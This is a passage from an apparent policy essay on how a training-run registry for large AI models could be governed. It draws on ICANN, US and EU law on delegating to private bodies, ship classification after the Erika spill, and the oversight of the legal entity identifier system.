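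In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs the .org domain to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities use .org addresses, and critics feared higher prices and weaker protection for speech. The registry's contract let ICANN approve or refuse a change of control, so ICANN had to decide whether a for-profit owner was acceptable, even though the sale required no change to how the root zone worked.

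California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the deal. The board did so on 30 April 2020, citing among other concerns the change to a for-profit owner and the $360 million of debt involved. These concerns were relevant to the future of .org but had little to do with keeping identifiers unique. ICANN, a technical coordinator, was judging a company's ownership and finances because it had a contractual right of approval.

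Both conflicts arose because ICANN controls something that only one party can hold. A training-run registry would be different as long as it only recorded facts. Developers would have no reason to compete for run number 2027-014, because it would give them no advantage over any other number. In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld argues that the internet root is worth capturing because everyone needs the same one, whereas developers can copy and retrain AI models without any central root. However, if developers needed a registry entry to buy chips, the registrar would control access to something valuable, and disputes over entries would follow.

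### Does a narrow mandate make a registry acceptable?

The political case for a narrow mandate is that governments may accept a record-keeper where they would refuse a regulator. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) sees no appetite for an AI body nearly as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also doubts that ICANN's success carries over to AI, because ICANN handles "an exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". The comparison therefore supports a training-run registry only if the registry is similarly narrow. That depends on whether its operator can record training runs without making policy, whether each entry has a correct answer, and whether the limits on its work will last.

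#### Separating recording from policy

The IETF and PTI separate rule-making from record-keeping well, because the IETF makes the assignment rule before anyone asks PTI to apply it. ICANN separates them less clearly for domain names, because it hosts the policy process, chooses among applicants and controls PTI, which keeps the record.

A training-run registrar would face many small policy questions, and a staff member who answered one by email could be deciding whom the law covers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training text for it. With a threshold of 10^26, the developer has to file if both amounts count, because they total 1.1 × 10^26, but not if only training counts.

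The registry could follow the IETF's example. Public authorities would write the counting rules. The operator would refer any question the rules left open to the authorities, then publish their answer and apply it to every company. This would be slower than letting the operator decide, and the authorities would need their own technical staff. Without such staff, they would probably approve whatever the operator suggested, and the operator would in effect make the rules.

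#### Entries with right answers

Two competent people with the same documents should agree on dates, company names and the country of a data centre. Training compute is less certain. If a registry accepted the 10 per cent error that McKernon and colleagues suggest, a company could honestly declare 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^26. Whether it had to file at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then depend on an estimate.

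Legislators could reduce the problem by setting the threshold for registration below the one for heavier duties. If filing began at 5 × 10^25, this company would have to register on either figure. Its entry would give the declared amount and the method of calculation, and each government would decide whether its own safety rules applied. Companies close to 5 × 10^25 could still dispute their totals, but the outcome would decide only whether they had to file a form, not whether they faced an audit.

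The registrar could also limit itself to certifying that a company declared a particular figure on a given date. It could confirm this even if the figure were wrong, and it would not have to settle scientific disputes. But the register would be only as reliable as the declarations in it, so someone else would have to check them.

#### Limits that last

Mandate drift occurs when a body's work gradually grows beyond what its founders agreed, often without a formal change to the mandate. Chris McElroy, whose CircleID article Datysgeld commented on, asks how AI bodies can avoid it when technical coordinators "inevitably become proxies for content regulation and political disputes". ICANN's record doesn't support "inevitably". In 2022, for instance, it refused to act against Russian domains. But its bylaws leave room for drift through contracts.

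ICANN's bylaws prevent anyone from challenging a registry agreement that was in force on 1 October 2016 by arguing that its terms exceed ICANN's mission. The same protection covers renewals of those agreements and later agreements that closely follow the old standard form. The bylaws also allow ICANN to enforce "public interest commitments", which are promises by a registry operator about how it will run its domain. ICANN can therefore hold an operator by contract to some duties that it might not be able to impose as rules.

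A training-run registry could expand its mandate in the same way if its terms of service required registrants to follow a particular safety standard. Its list of forbidden powers should therefore cover contracts as well as formal rules. A limit on how its data can be used would prevent another kind of expansion. Export-control officials might ask for chip figures to investigate smuggling, and tax officials might want the value of the hardware. Each request could be reasonable by itself, but a company that expected its filing to reach six agencies would have more reason to omit information.

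Limits last longer if the operator can't amend them alone. In May 2026, ICANN's board approved changes to the rules on monitoring and reviewing the naming function, but the changes still needed the Empowered Community's approval. The group for internet addresses announced its support in July (CADE, *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*, 2026). A registry's founders could require a large majority of participating governments to approve any new power. They would need to make the compute threshold easier to change, because otherwise it will soon be out of date.

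### Who sets the threshold

The threshold determines which developers must file, so setting it is a policy decision even if everything afterwards is clerical. Reasonable drafters of AI treaties can disagree widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four: those of Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. All four would ban training above a certain amount of compute, and three would also monitor or license smaller runs.

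| Proposal | Lower threshold | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, monitoring | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, licensing | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, licensing | 10^27 FLOP |

The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute that the most permissive ones allow. With the 60,000 chips in the sample registry entry, a developer would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 hours and 10^27 FLOP in about 16 months. The planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under the proposals of Scher and Al Ramiah, but Miotti and Aguirre would allow it with a licence.

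The choice of threshold depends on how dangerous the drafters think the models are, how much they would give up to prevent a disaster, and how many projects they believe inspectors can watch, so a registrar couldn't settle it by studying chips more closely. Miotti had earlier co-written a proposal with a threshold of 10^21, a ten-thousandth of the later proposal's licensing threshold. A registry that only records runs needn't adopt any of these bans, but governments would still disagree about its threshold for related reasons.

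#### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms allow developers to train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

where C(0) is the compute needed at the start and g the yearly improvement. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would later require:

| Years from now | If algorithms become 3 times more efficient a year | If they become 6 times more efficient a year |
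|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

At the slower rate, a developer could train the same model with compute well below a fixed threshold of 10^26 after one year, and with about a ninth of the threshold after two. The register would still record the largest runs but miss models it was designed to include. Real progress is less regular than the formula. It varies between tasks, and researchers can measure it only by deciding which models count as equally capable.

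For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds aimed at dangerous capabilities to fall over time. They also warn that a lower threshold brings in more actors and smaller facilities, which are harder to detect. The threshold for a register of frontier runs may instead need to rise. If companies keep building larger clusters, a fixed threshold will cover more and more runs that are no longer close to the largest. Founders therefore have to decide whether the register follows the frontier or a fixed level of capability before they decide whether its threshold should rise or fall.

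#### Three ways to keep it current

Governments or another public overseer could set the threshold and review it every year. This keeps the decision with politically accountable people, who can respond to a discovery that no formula anticipated. California has a weaker version, in which a state department recommends changes to the definition. An international version could deadlock. If every government had to agree, one that hosted large developers could keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to vote for a new one.

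A formula would avoid this by changing the number automatically. Founders who expected efficiency to triple each year could divide the threshold by three every January. But if efficiency rose sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. They could instead require an annual estimate, but then the argument would be with whoever produced it. A formula based on the largest registered run is easier to apply, because the register holds the necessary data. The threshold might be a tenth of the largest run registered in the previous year, which would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the sample entry were the largest. Under this rule, one company could raise everybody's threshold with an exceptionally large run.

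Founders could also give the threshold an expiry date. The US government's contract with ICANN had one, which regularly forced a decision on whether to continue. If the duty to register ended on that date, opponents would need only to delay. If the threshold instead dropped to a strict default, such as 10^24 FLOP, the governments most reluctant to burden their companies would have a strong reason to negotiate, but they might also refuse to join the registry.

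The most workable arrangement probably combines all three. The overseers would set each threshold for two years, by a majority large enough to include the main AI powers. If they couldn't agree on the next threshold in time, a formula in the founding agreement would adjust the old one within a fixed limit, such as a factor of three in either direction, until they agreed. The operator would publish data on how many runs each possible threshold would cover but would have no vote.

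## Delegating public functions to a private or hybrid body

If governments set the threshold and the counting rules but have a company or nonprofit receive the filings, check them and keep the list, they delegate a public function. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who then acts on the principal's behalf. A principal must grant the authority and be able to take it back. By this test, the US government was ICANN's principal while it held the contract for the IANA functions, and no government has been since October 2016.

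Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, reserve the term "international delegation" for grants of authority by two or more states. The body that receives the authority may be private. This definition excludes a contract between one government and one company, as well as a private group that keeps its own list of large models without a mandate.

### Why states delegate, and what can go wrong

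Governments delegate to obtain expertise, to share the cost of a task, or to do something that none of them can do alone. No government can compile a complete list of training runs alone, because the developer, the cloud provider and the data centre may be in three different countries. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate more readily as the benefits grow, and less readily when they want different things or when voting rules don't match the distribution of power. If every state had one vote over a training-run registry, countries with no frontier developers could outvote the United States and China, so neither would be likely to join.

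An agent may also act in ways its principal doesn't want, which Hawkins and colleagues call agency slack. One form is shirking, in which the agent does too little. A registrar's staff might accept every filing without comparing the declared compute with the declared chips. The other is slippage, in which the agent pursues its own policy. Staff might add questions about safety testing to the form because they think governments should have included them.

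Governments can limit slack before they appoint an operator by screening candidates for conflicts of interest. The contract can then specify which figures the operator must compare, or it can require an accurate register and leave the method to the operator. Governments can also demand quarterly reports on late filings and corrections, and have an auditor compare a sample of entries with the original documents. If the work is poor, they can cut the budget or end the contract. They can't credibly threaten to end it if the operator has the only copy of the records, so the contract should require the operator to keep an up-to-date copy with a public body and help with any handover.

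An agent with loose instructions may still have little freedom. The United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as wide discretion with little autonomy. Conversely, if nobody reads its reports, a registrar with a detailed rulebook may have more freedom than one with broad discretion and attentive overseers.

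### Trustees and volunteers

Governments sometimes want a delegate that can act independently of them. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and investors who expect this won't believe the promise. They are more likely to believe it if ministers can't tell the central bank what rates to set, so tight control would defeat the purpose of delegating. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), compares this kind of delegate to a trustee who manages property for someone else.

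An agent that takes instructions from governments can do most of a registrar's work. It is less suited to investigating whether a company has filed false figures, because the company's home government has an interest in the result. If the US government could order the registrar to drop a query about an American developer, China would have no reason to trust the register, and the US would have the same concern about Chinese developers. The founders could let governments jointly change the rules for all entries but forbid any government to give instructions about a particular entry.

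Public bodies can also work through private ones without granting them any authority. Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An international organisation finds intermediaries that already share its aims and supports them with money, information or endorsement. The intermediaries then try to influence the companies or states the organisation wants to reach. For example, the UN Environment Programme supported the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that writes standards for companies' environmental reports. The Programme could not command the initiative, and companies were free to ignore the standards.

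A UN office could support a research group that estimates the compute used for published models. This arrangement could start within months because no legislature would have to act. But the group could stop or change its methods at any time, and developers would not have to answer its questions. Its list of models would be weakest on those that companies keep for internal use, since outsiders have little information from which to estimate their compute.

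### What American courts allow

American courts limit how far the government may hand its powers to private parties, following a pattern set by two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a later law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

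The U.S. Supreme Court, in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), applied the same distinction to a private administrator whose work resembles a registrar's. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A nonprofit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, manages the fund. Each carrier pays a percentage of its revenue, which the FCC calculates every quarter:

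contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund / projected revenue of all contributing carriers

In the first quarter of 2022, the contribution factor for the US Universal Service Fund was 25.2 per cent, so a carrier that projected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. The Universal Service Administrative Company, the private company that administers the fund, adds up the revenue figures that carriers submit and estimates the fund's expenses. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the company was in effect setting the charge.

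Six of the nine justices disagreed. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of its decisions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The company sends the FCC its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter and its revenue projections at least 30 days before, so the FCC has time to revise them before it sets the factor.

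The challengers pointed out that the FCC's rules treat the factor as "deemed approved" 14 days after publication. The Court replied that the FCC has already reviewed the projections and issued the factor by then, and that the 14 days only give it a last chance to revise its decision. A registry would be much harder to defend if its operator's decisions took effect automatically after 14 days without an official reviewing them first.

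Congress had also described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, and the Court accepted that the FCC could update it. The statute still limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. A federal law could probably let an agency revise a compute threshold on the same basis if Congress stated what the threshold was meant to capture.

Punishment by a private body has met more resistance. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage. FINRA is the private body that regulates American securities brokers. Federal law requires almost all brokers to be members, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission could review an expulsion, but the firm might have closed by then. The court found this arrangement probably unconstitutional.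 It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the Commission had reviewed the case or the time to request a review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and FINRA could continue its proceedings.

Appeals courts disagree about milder penalties. In 2020 Congress authorised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. At first, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only check whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules.

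In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit found that the amendment had cured the problem with rulemaking. But it held the law's enforcement provisions unconstitutional because the Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's approval. The FTC can reconsider a sanction only after the Authority has imposed it.

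The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law six months earlier. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that the Authority does not have the final say over either the rules or their enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The law firm FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026). Meanwhile, the founders of a registry could avoid the dispute by having a public agency approve every penalty before it takes effect.

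These rulings would be awkward to apply to an international operator. The FCC can control its administrator because no other government has a claim on that administrator. If a registry's operator served 12 governments, no American agency could appoint the whole board or approve the budget alone. The US government would still want final authority over any duty that binds American companies, and the other governments would want the same for theirs. Each government could have that authority if it made the final decisions about its own companies and the central record had no legal effect of its own.

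### What EU law allows

The equivalent limit in European law comes from a 1958 judgment of the European Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the European Commission, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. It left the daily work, including calculating levies on steel companies, to two private-law bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court annulled the demand.

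Under the Meroni doctrine, an institution can't delegate more power than it has, and the delegate must observe the duties that would have bound the institution. The High Authority would have had to give reasons for its decisions and publish certain data if it had acted itself, but it had not placed these duties on the Brussels bodies. The Court also allowed an institution to delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could review against objective criteria. Wide discretion would let the delegate make policy, and the institution would no longer be responsible for it.

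The Court relaxed this restriction in January 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, had an emergency power to ban short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that the power gave ESMA too much discretion, since it had to judge whether a threat to financial stability was serious enough. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set conditions for its use. ESMA could act only if national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately, it had to consult another EU body, and its measures were temporary.

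The judgment supports delegation to public agencies more than to private operators. The Court noted that ESMA was an EU body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private bodies in Meroni. Under the AI Act, the Commission could probably have a private operator number the notices from developers and maintain the published list. It would be much riskier to let that operator decide whether a model above 10^25 FLOP exceptionally poses no systemic risk, because that decision involves discretion and determines the developer's duties.

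### Which registry tasks an operator could take on

American and European judges start from different constitutions, but both look at whether a public authority has fixed the rule in advance and whether it can correct the private body's decision before it does serious damage. Tasks that pass both tests are safe to delegate. Bradley and Kelley list eight types of authority that states can delegate, from research and advice to legislation, and a registry would involve most of them.

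| Registry task | Type of authority | Role of a private operator | What public authorities keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive, number and publish entries | Policy implementation | Does the work | A full copy of the record and the power to correct it |
| Check that forms are complete and the figures agree | Monitoring | Applies published tests | Appeals from companies |
| Collect fees | Policy implementation | Sends the bills | Approval of the budget and the rate |
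| Estimate how many runs a new threshold would cover | Research and advice | Publishes the estimate | The choice of threshold |
| Draft counting rules | Agenda-setting | Makes proposals | The power to reject or change them |
| Decide whether a doubtful run is covered | Adjudication | Gives a provisional opinion | A fresh decision before any duty applies |
| Inspect a data centre | Monitoring and enforcement | Supplies experts at an official's request | The order to inspect |
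| Set the threshold | Regulation | None | The whole decision |
| Impose fines or suspend a company | Enforcement | Reports the facts | The whole decision |

Fee collection is easy to delegate once someone else has fixed the amount, even though it looks like a government power. Suppose the overseers approve a budget of $8 million and the operator expects 40 entries. The operator only has to divide the budget by the number of entries, which gives a fee of $200,000 each, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample run's $280 million cost. If the operator could choose its own budget, or charge some companies more than others, it would need much closer supervision.

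Clerical decisions can also harm a company. If chip sellers served only registered developers, an operator could delay a training run by weeks if it rejected a form as incomplete. Similarly, expulsion from FINRA can close a brokerage before anyone reviews the decision. The founders could require the operator to issue a provisional registration number immediately and let only a public authority refuse registration.

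Bradley and Kelley also list redelegation, in which the delegate passes its authority on. The Horseracing Authority was supposed to contract its anti-doping work to the US Anti-Doping Agency, a private nonprofit. The partnership fell through, and a unit of Drug Free Sport International now investigates and brings charges. A registry's operator might similarly hire one company to store confidential filings and another to check figures. Because the operator would no longer do this work itself, its overseers would need the right to approve these contracts and audit the subcontractors.

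### Ship classification and the Erika

Governments have long delegated harder tasks than these in shipping. Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is responsible under international conventions for its safety. Most flag states don't have enough surveyors in ports around the world, so they authorise private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in Britain or RINA in Italy, to inspect ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf. The societies also write technical rules for hulls and machinery, and insurers rely on them to confirm that ships meet those rules. The shipowner chooses the society and pays for the survey.

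A surveyor has to judge whether a corroded steel frame is still strong enough, and usually no official reviews the decision before the ship sails. The surveyor works for a classification society, and a dissatisfied owner can move the ship to another one. By the table's criteria, this judgment is one of the tasks that flag states should be most reluctant to delegate, yet they delegate it to a body with a reason to be lenient.

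In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its structure was badly corroded. The owner had moved it from another classification society to RINA in 1998, and its certificates were valid. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and Total, the oil company that had chartered it. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

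The EU tightened its common rules for classification societies in 2001 and 2009. A society now needs EU recognition before it can certify ships for member states. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control it, and it may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. The European Maritime Safety Agency, which the EU created in 2002, sends inspectors to the societies' offices. The Commission assesses each society at least every two years and can fine it or withdraw its recognition. When a ship changes society, the old one must hand over the ship's complete history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs.

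Shipowners still choose and pay the classification societies. The reforms made it harder for owners to escape a strict surveyor by switching societies, and they gave the public overseer its own source of information about the societies' work. Competing registry operators would create the same temptation to switch. If one operator questioned a developer's figures, the developer could file its next run with another, unless the first operator had to pass on its unresolved questions. A single operator would avoid this problem but would be harder for governments to replace.

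A private body that works for a state doesn't automatically share the state's immunity from lawsuits. In 2006 a ferry registered in Panama and certified by RINA sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. When relatives and survivors sued RINA in Italy, it claimed immunity because it had acted for Panama. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that RINA would be immune only if it had exercised public powers, and that certifying ships for a fee under a private contract normally doesn't involve such powers. A registry's operator would therefore need insurance, or a treaty that expressly limited its liability.

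Port inspections are another safeguard in shipping. Officials in any port can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, even if its papers are in order. European port authorities publish inspection results by flag and by classification society, so careless surveys eventually show up in the figures. A registry would lack this safeguard because a training run never leaves its data centre, so foreign officials have no occasion to inspect it.

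### Certifying states instead of companies

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also audits flag states, and these audits have been mandatory for its members since 2016. The auditors examine how a country supervises its fleet, including the classification societies that act for it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system, in which an International AI Organization would certify that each state's regulation of AI meets agreed minimum standards. The organisation would have no authority over AI companies, which the states would regulate.

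For a training-run registry, this would mean a national register in each participating country and an international auditor that examined how well the registrars worked. Suppose a country's register has 40 entries, 4 of them false. If the auditor draws 10 entries at random and checks them against the developers' records, the probability that the sample contains none of the false ones is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30.

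The auditor therefore has a 70 per cent chance of drawing at least one. A sample from the register cannot include runs that nobody entered, so the auditor would also have to ask how the registrar looks for such runs and test that method on the country's data centres.

Jurisdictional certification avoids much of the difficulty with American and European law, because each government keeps its powers over its own companies. It also protects secrets, because only domestic regulators would need to deal with the laboratories. Trager and colleagues contrast this with a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit facilities directly. Governments with leading AI laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would learn how to build the same models. States with few experts could, though, ask the certifying organisation to monitor companies for them.

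Certified states would press others to comply by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. After a transition period, the organisation could make these bans a condition of certification. International sanctions usually fail when each government waits for others to bear the cost. Under this model, a government that refused to impose the bans would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing them only by acting together.

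It is harder to imagine that mechanism working against the largest states. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, every other member would have to block American AI products or lose its own access to the certified market. The board would be under enormous pressure to find American regulation good enough. To prevent political misuse, Trager and colleagues want the board to include states with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society. A mixed board might resist a small country's lobbying, but it would do little to reduce the economic harm to members from a trade war with the largest economy.

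The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work, so a government could keep a training run out of the audit by moving it to a defence laboratory. An import ban affects products, so it puts little direct pressure on a company that trains a model only for its own research, though a ban on chip exports might put more.

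### The case for keeping the work in government

McKernon and colleagues advised governments to run their registries with little outsourcing, and they are right about the functions in the lower half of the table. A private operator shouldn't set thresholds or punish companies. A government that already has a competent office, as New York does, gains little by outsourcing even the clerical work.

No single government could run an international register for all the others. The United States and China would not send their developers' filings to each other's agencies, such as the US Department of Commerce or the Cyberspace Administration of China. States could give the work to an intergovernmental secretariat instead of a private or hybrid body. This is a serious alternative for a register that only records facts, since the UN already keeps the register of space objects without a private operator.

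The main advantage of a private or hybrid operator is that a few willing governments could appoint one by contract, without waiting for a treaty or for a UN body to accept the task. They could also replace it when the contract ended, which is much harder with an international organisation that has its own treaty and permanent staff. If states could agree quickly on an existing UN office, they would have little reason to add a company.

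McKernon and colleagues also worry that officials will learn less about AI if someone else handles the filings. Governments can avoid this if companies file with their own governments first. National officials would read the entries and question the companies. The operator would then receive the agreed fields and match them across borders, for example by comparing a French developer's entry with a Norwegian data centre's confirmation.

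Delegation would still cost more than the operator's budget. Hawkins and colleagues count the money and effort that principals spend on contracts and supervision as part of the loss from delegating, even when the agent is honest. Each participating government would need a few engineers who could read the operator's reports and spot implausible figures.

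## Public oversight of a private registry: the legal entity identifier system

Engineers who spot an implausible figure can do little about it unless their governments have some power over the operator. Oversight means having continuing power to approve an operator's rules, see its records, appoint or remove the people who run it, and replace the operator itself. A government that signs a five-year contract and doesn't check on the operator until the contract ends has delegated the work without overseeing it.

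The legal entity identifier (LEI) system is probably the closest working example of a private registry that many governments oversee together. An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation in financial transactions. A Swiss foundation runs the system, accredited organisations issue the codes, and a committee of public authorities oversees both. ICANN has had no comparable overseer since the US government gave up its oversight role.

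### One code for every company

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out who stood to lose how much. Lehman had traded through many subsidiaries, which other firms recorded under different codes and spellings. Staff had to match the names before they could add up the debts.

In November 2011, the leaders of the G20 countries asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to help prepare a common identifier. They endorsed its plan the following June. The FSB's *Implementing the Global Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) System* (2012) required the Regulatory Oversight Committee to be in place before the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) could be set up. The committee started in January 2013, according to GLEIF's *Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC)*, and GLEIF dates its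 own first board meeting to 26 June 2014. The authorities therefore had about 17 months in which they could settle standards before the foundation had its own staff and software to protect.

The committee also did some of the operator's work, endorsing the organisations that issued codes until GLEIF took over the evaluation of new candidates in October 2015 (GLEIF, 2015).

The charter of the Regulatory Oversight Committee (2020) required only 11 authorities to start, including at least three each from North America, Europe and Asia and two from the rest of the world. About 45 had joined before the first meeting, with another 15 as observers, according to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee Set to Take Charge of LEI Development*. European and American regulators made up 49 per cent of the early membership, and JWG's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* noted that Brazil and Australia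 were absent. By 2015 the committee had more than 60 authorities from over 40 countries, according to Mondo Visione. Its members try to decide by consensus, and a member that objects can delay a decision for a short, fixed period.

### What the committee can make the foundation do

The committee has less power under GLEIF's *Statutes of August 7, 2018* (2018) than under the charter. The charter makes it the "ultimate authority" over the system and lets it review and approve every decision on the foundation's governance and strategy. Under the statutes, the foundation's board is the supreme governing body, and the committee's recommendations do not bind it. If the board declines to follow a recommendation in full, it must promptly publish its reasons, unless confidentiality prevents this.

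| Power | What the overseers have | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve rules | The committee sets the system's standards and comments on the foundation's by-laws, budgets and plans | The board can reject its recommendations if it explains why |
| See records | Access to documents, on-site reviews and independent audits | Members must keep non-public information confidential |
| Appoint or remove | The FSB, as founder, can appoint or remove a director at any time | It must first ask the committee for a recommendation |
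| Replace | The committee can end the foundation's designation as operator | The foundation owns the system's intellectual property |

Under the statutes, the committee also loses its chance to comment on a proposal if it misses the agreed deadline. This is a risk for a body with dozens of members who seek consensus. In a training-run registry, the overseers' silence could count as consent on routine matters such as office leases, but a new counting rule would need their express approval.

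Replacing the foundation would be difficult. A successor would need the rights to the system as well as the committee's designation, and the statutes don't require the foundation to transfer those rights if it loses the designation. The statutes cover the foundation's assets only in a liquidation, when all of them must go to another tax-exempt body with similar aims. In a new registry, the operator's duty to help with a handover should therefore cover software and rights as well as records.

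In practice, the two bodies seem to settle appointments before they can become disputes, though the evidence here does not show how a serious disagreement would end. In February 2024 the board recorded in its minutes that its candidate for chief executive had met the committee's chairs (GLEIF, 2024). In May it recorded a "No Objection Declaration" from the committee for three new directors (GLEIF, 2024). Four committee members attend board meetings as observers (GLEIF, *ROC Observers*). They have no vote, but the statutes let them ask the board to defer a matter until the committee has considered it.

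The regulators also have financial leverage over the foundation that neither document mentions. GLEIF is funded mainly by fees that depend on the number of registrants, and many companies register because a regulator requires it. If the main financial authorities stopped requiring the code, the foundation would lose much of its income.

### A firm applies for a code

Under European rules that took effect on 3 January 2018, an investment firm may not act on the instructions of a client without a legal entity identifier (LEI). Britain kept the requirement when it left the EU, so a British manufacturer that wants its bank to buy government bonds must first have an LEI. Verena Ross, then executive director of ESMA, the EU's securities markets agency, called this the "no-LEI-no-TRADE" rule in a speech reproduced in Markets Media's *ESMA’s Verena Ross* (2018). She said supervisors need the code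 to watch the markets effectively.

The manufacturer applies to an accredited issuer, called a Local Operating Unit. It can choose among several, including issuers outside its own country. It can also apply through an agent, or through a validation agent, which is a business such as a bank that already checks its customers' identity. Biometric Update's *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust* reports that there are more than 20 validation agents.

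The company supplies its legal name, registered address and company number, and says whether a parent company includes it in consolidated accounts. The issuer compares these details with the official companies register and assigns the code. The last two characters are check digits calculated from the other 18, so software can catch most typing errors. Anyone can look up the record for free.

Issuers set their own prices, according to the *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) update* from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. TFOT's *LEI Register Review 2026* (2026), a promotional article about one agent, lists a price of $75 for one year or $55 a year on a five-year contract. Issuers pass part of their income to GLEIF, which may charge only enough to recover its costs.

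The company now has its code, and the bank buys the bonds. A year later, the LEI issuer asks the company to confirm or update its details and pay again. If the company does nothing, its record lapses, which shows users that nobody has checked the details recently. The code still identifies the same company, and Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, stressed in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that a lapsed LEI is not invalid.

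The code also survives when its issuer closes. The Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in the second quarter of 2026 and transferred about 2,200 records to a newly accredited Croatian issuer, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026).

Two weeks before the trading rule took effect, ESMA learned that many clients would not have a code in time and allowed a six-month grace period, CMS's *ESMA/FCA* (2017) reports. During that period, a firm could serve a client without an LEI if it first obtained the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. National regulators had to change their software to accept codes issued after the trade, according to an ESMA statement. ESMA refused to extend the grace period past the start of July, and regulators moved from monitoring to supervisory action, A-Team Insight reported.

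This pressure came from EU law, since the committee's charter creates no legal duties. Each jurisdiction decides how widely to require the LEI. Nine US federal bodies adopted it as their joint standard (Federal Register, *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards*, 2026). The rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but it changes no company's reporting until an agency writes the standard into its own requirements (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026).

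### More than a third of the codes have lapsed

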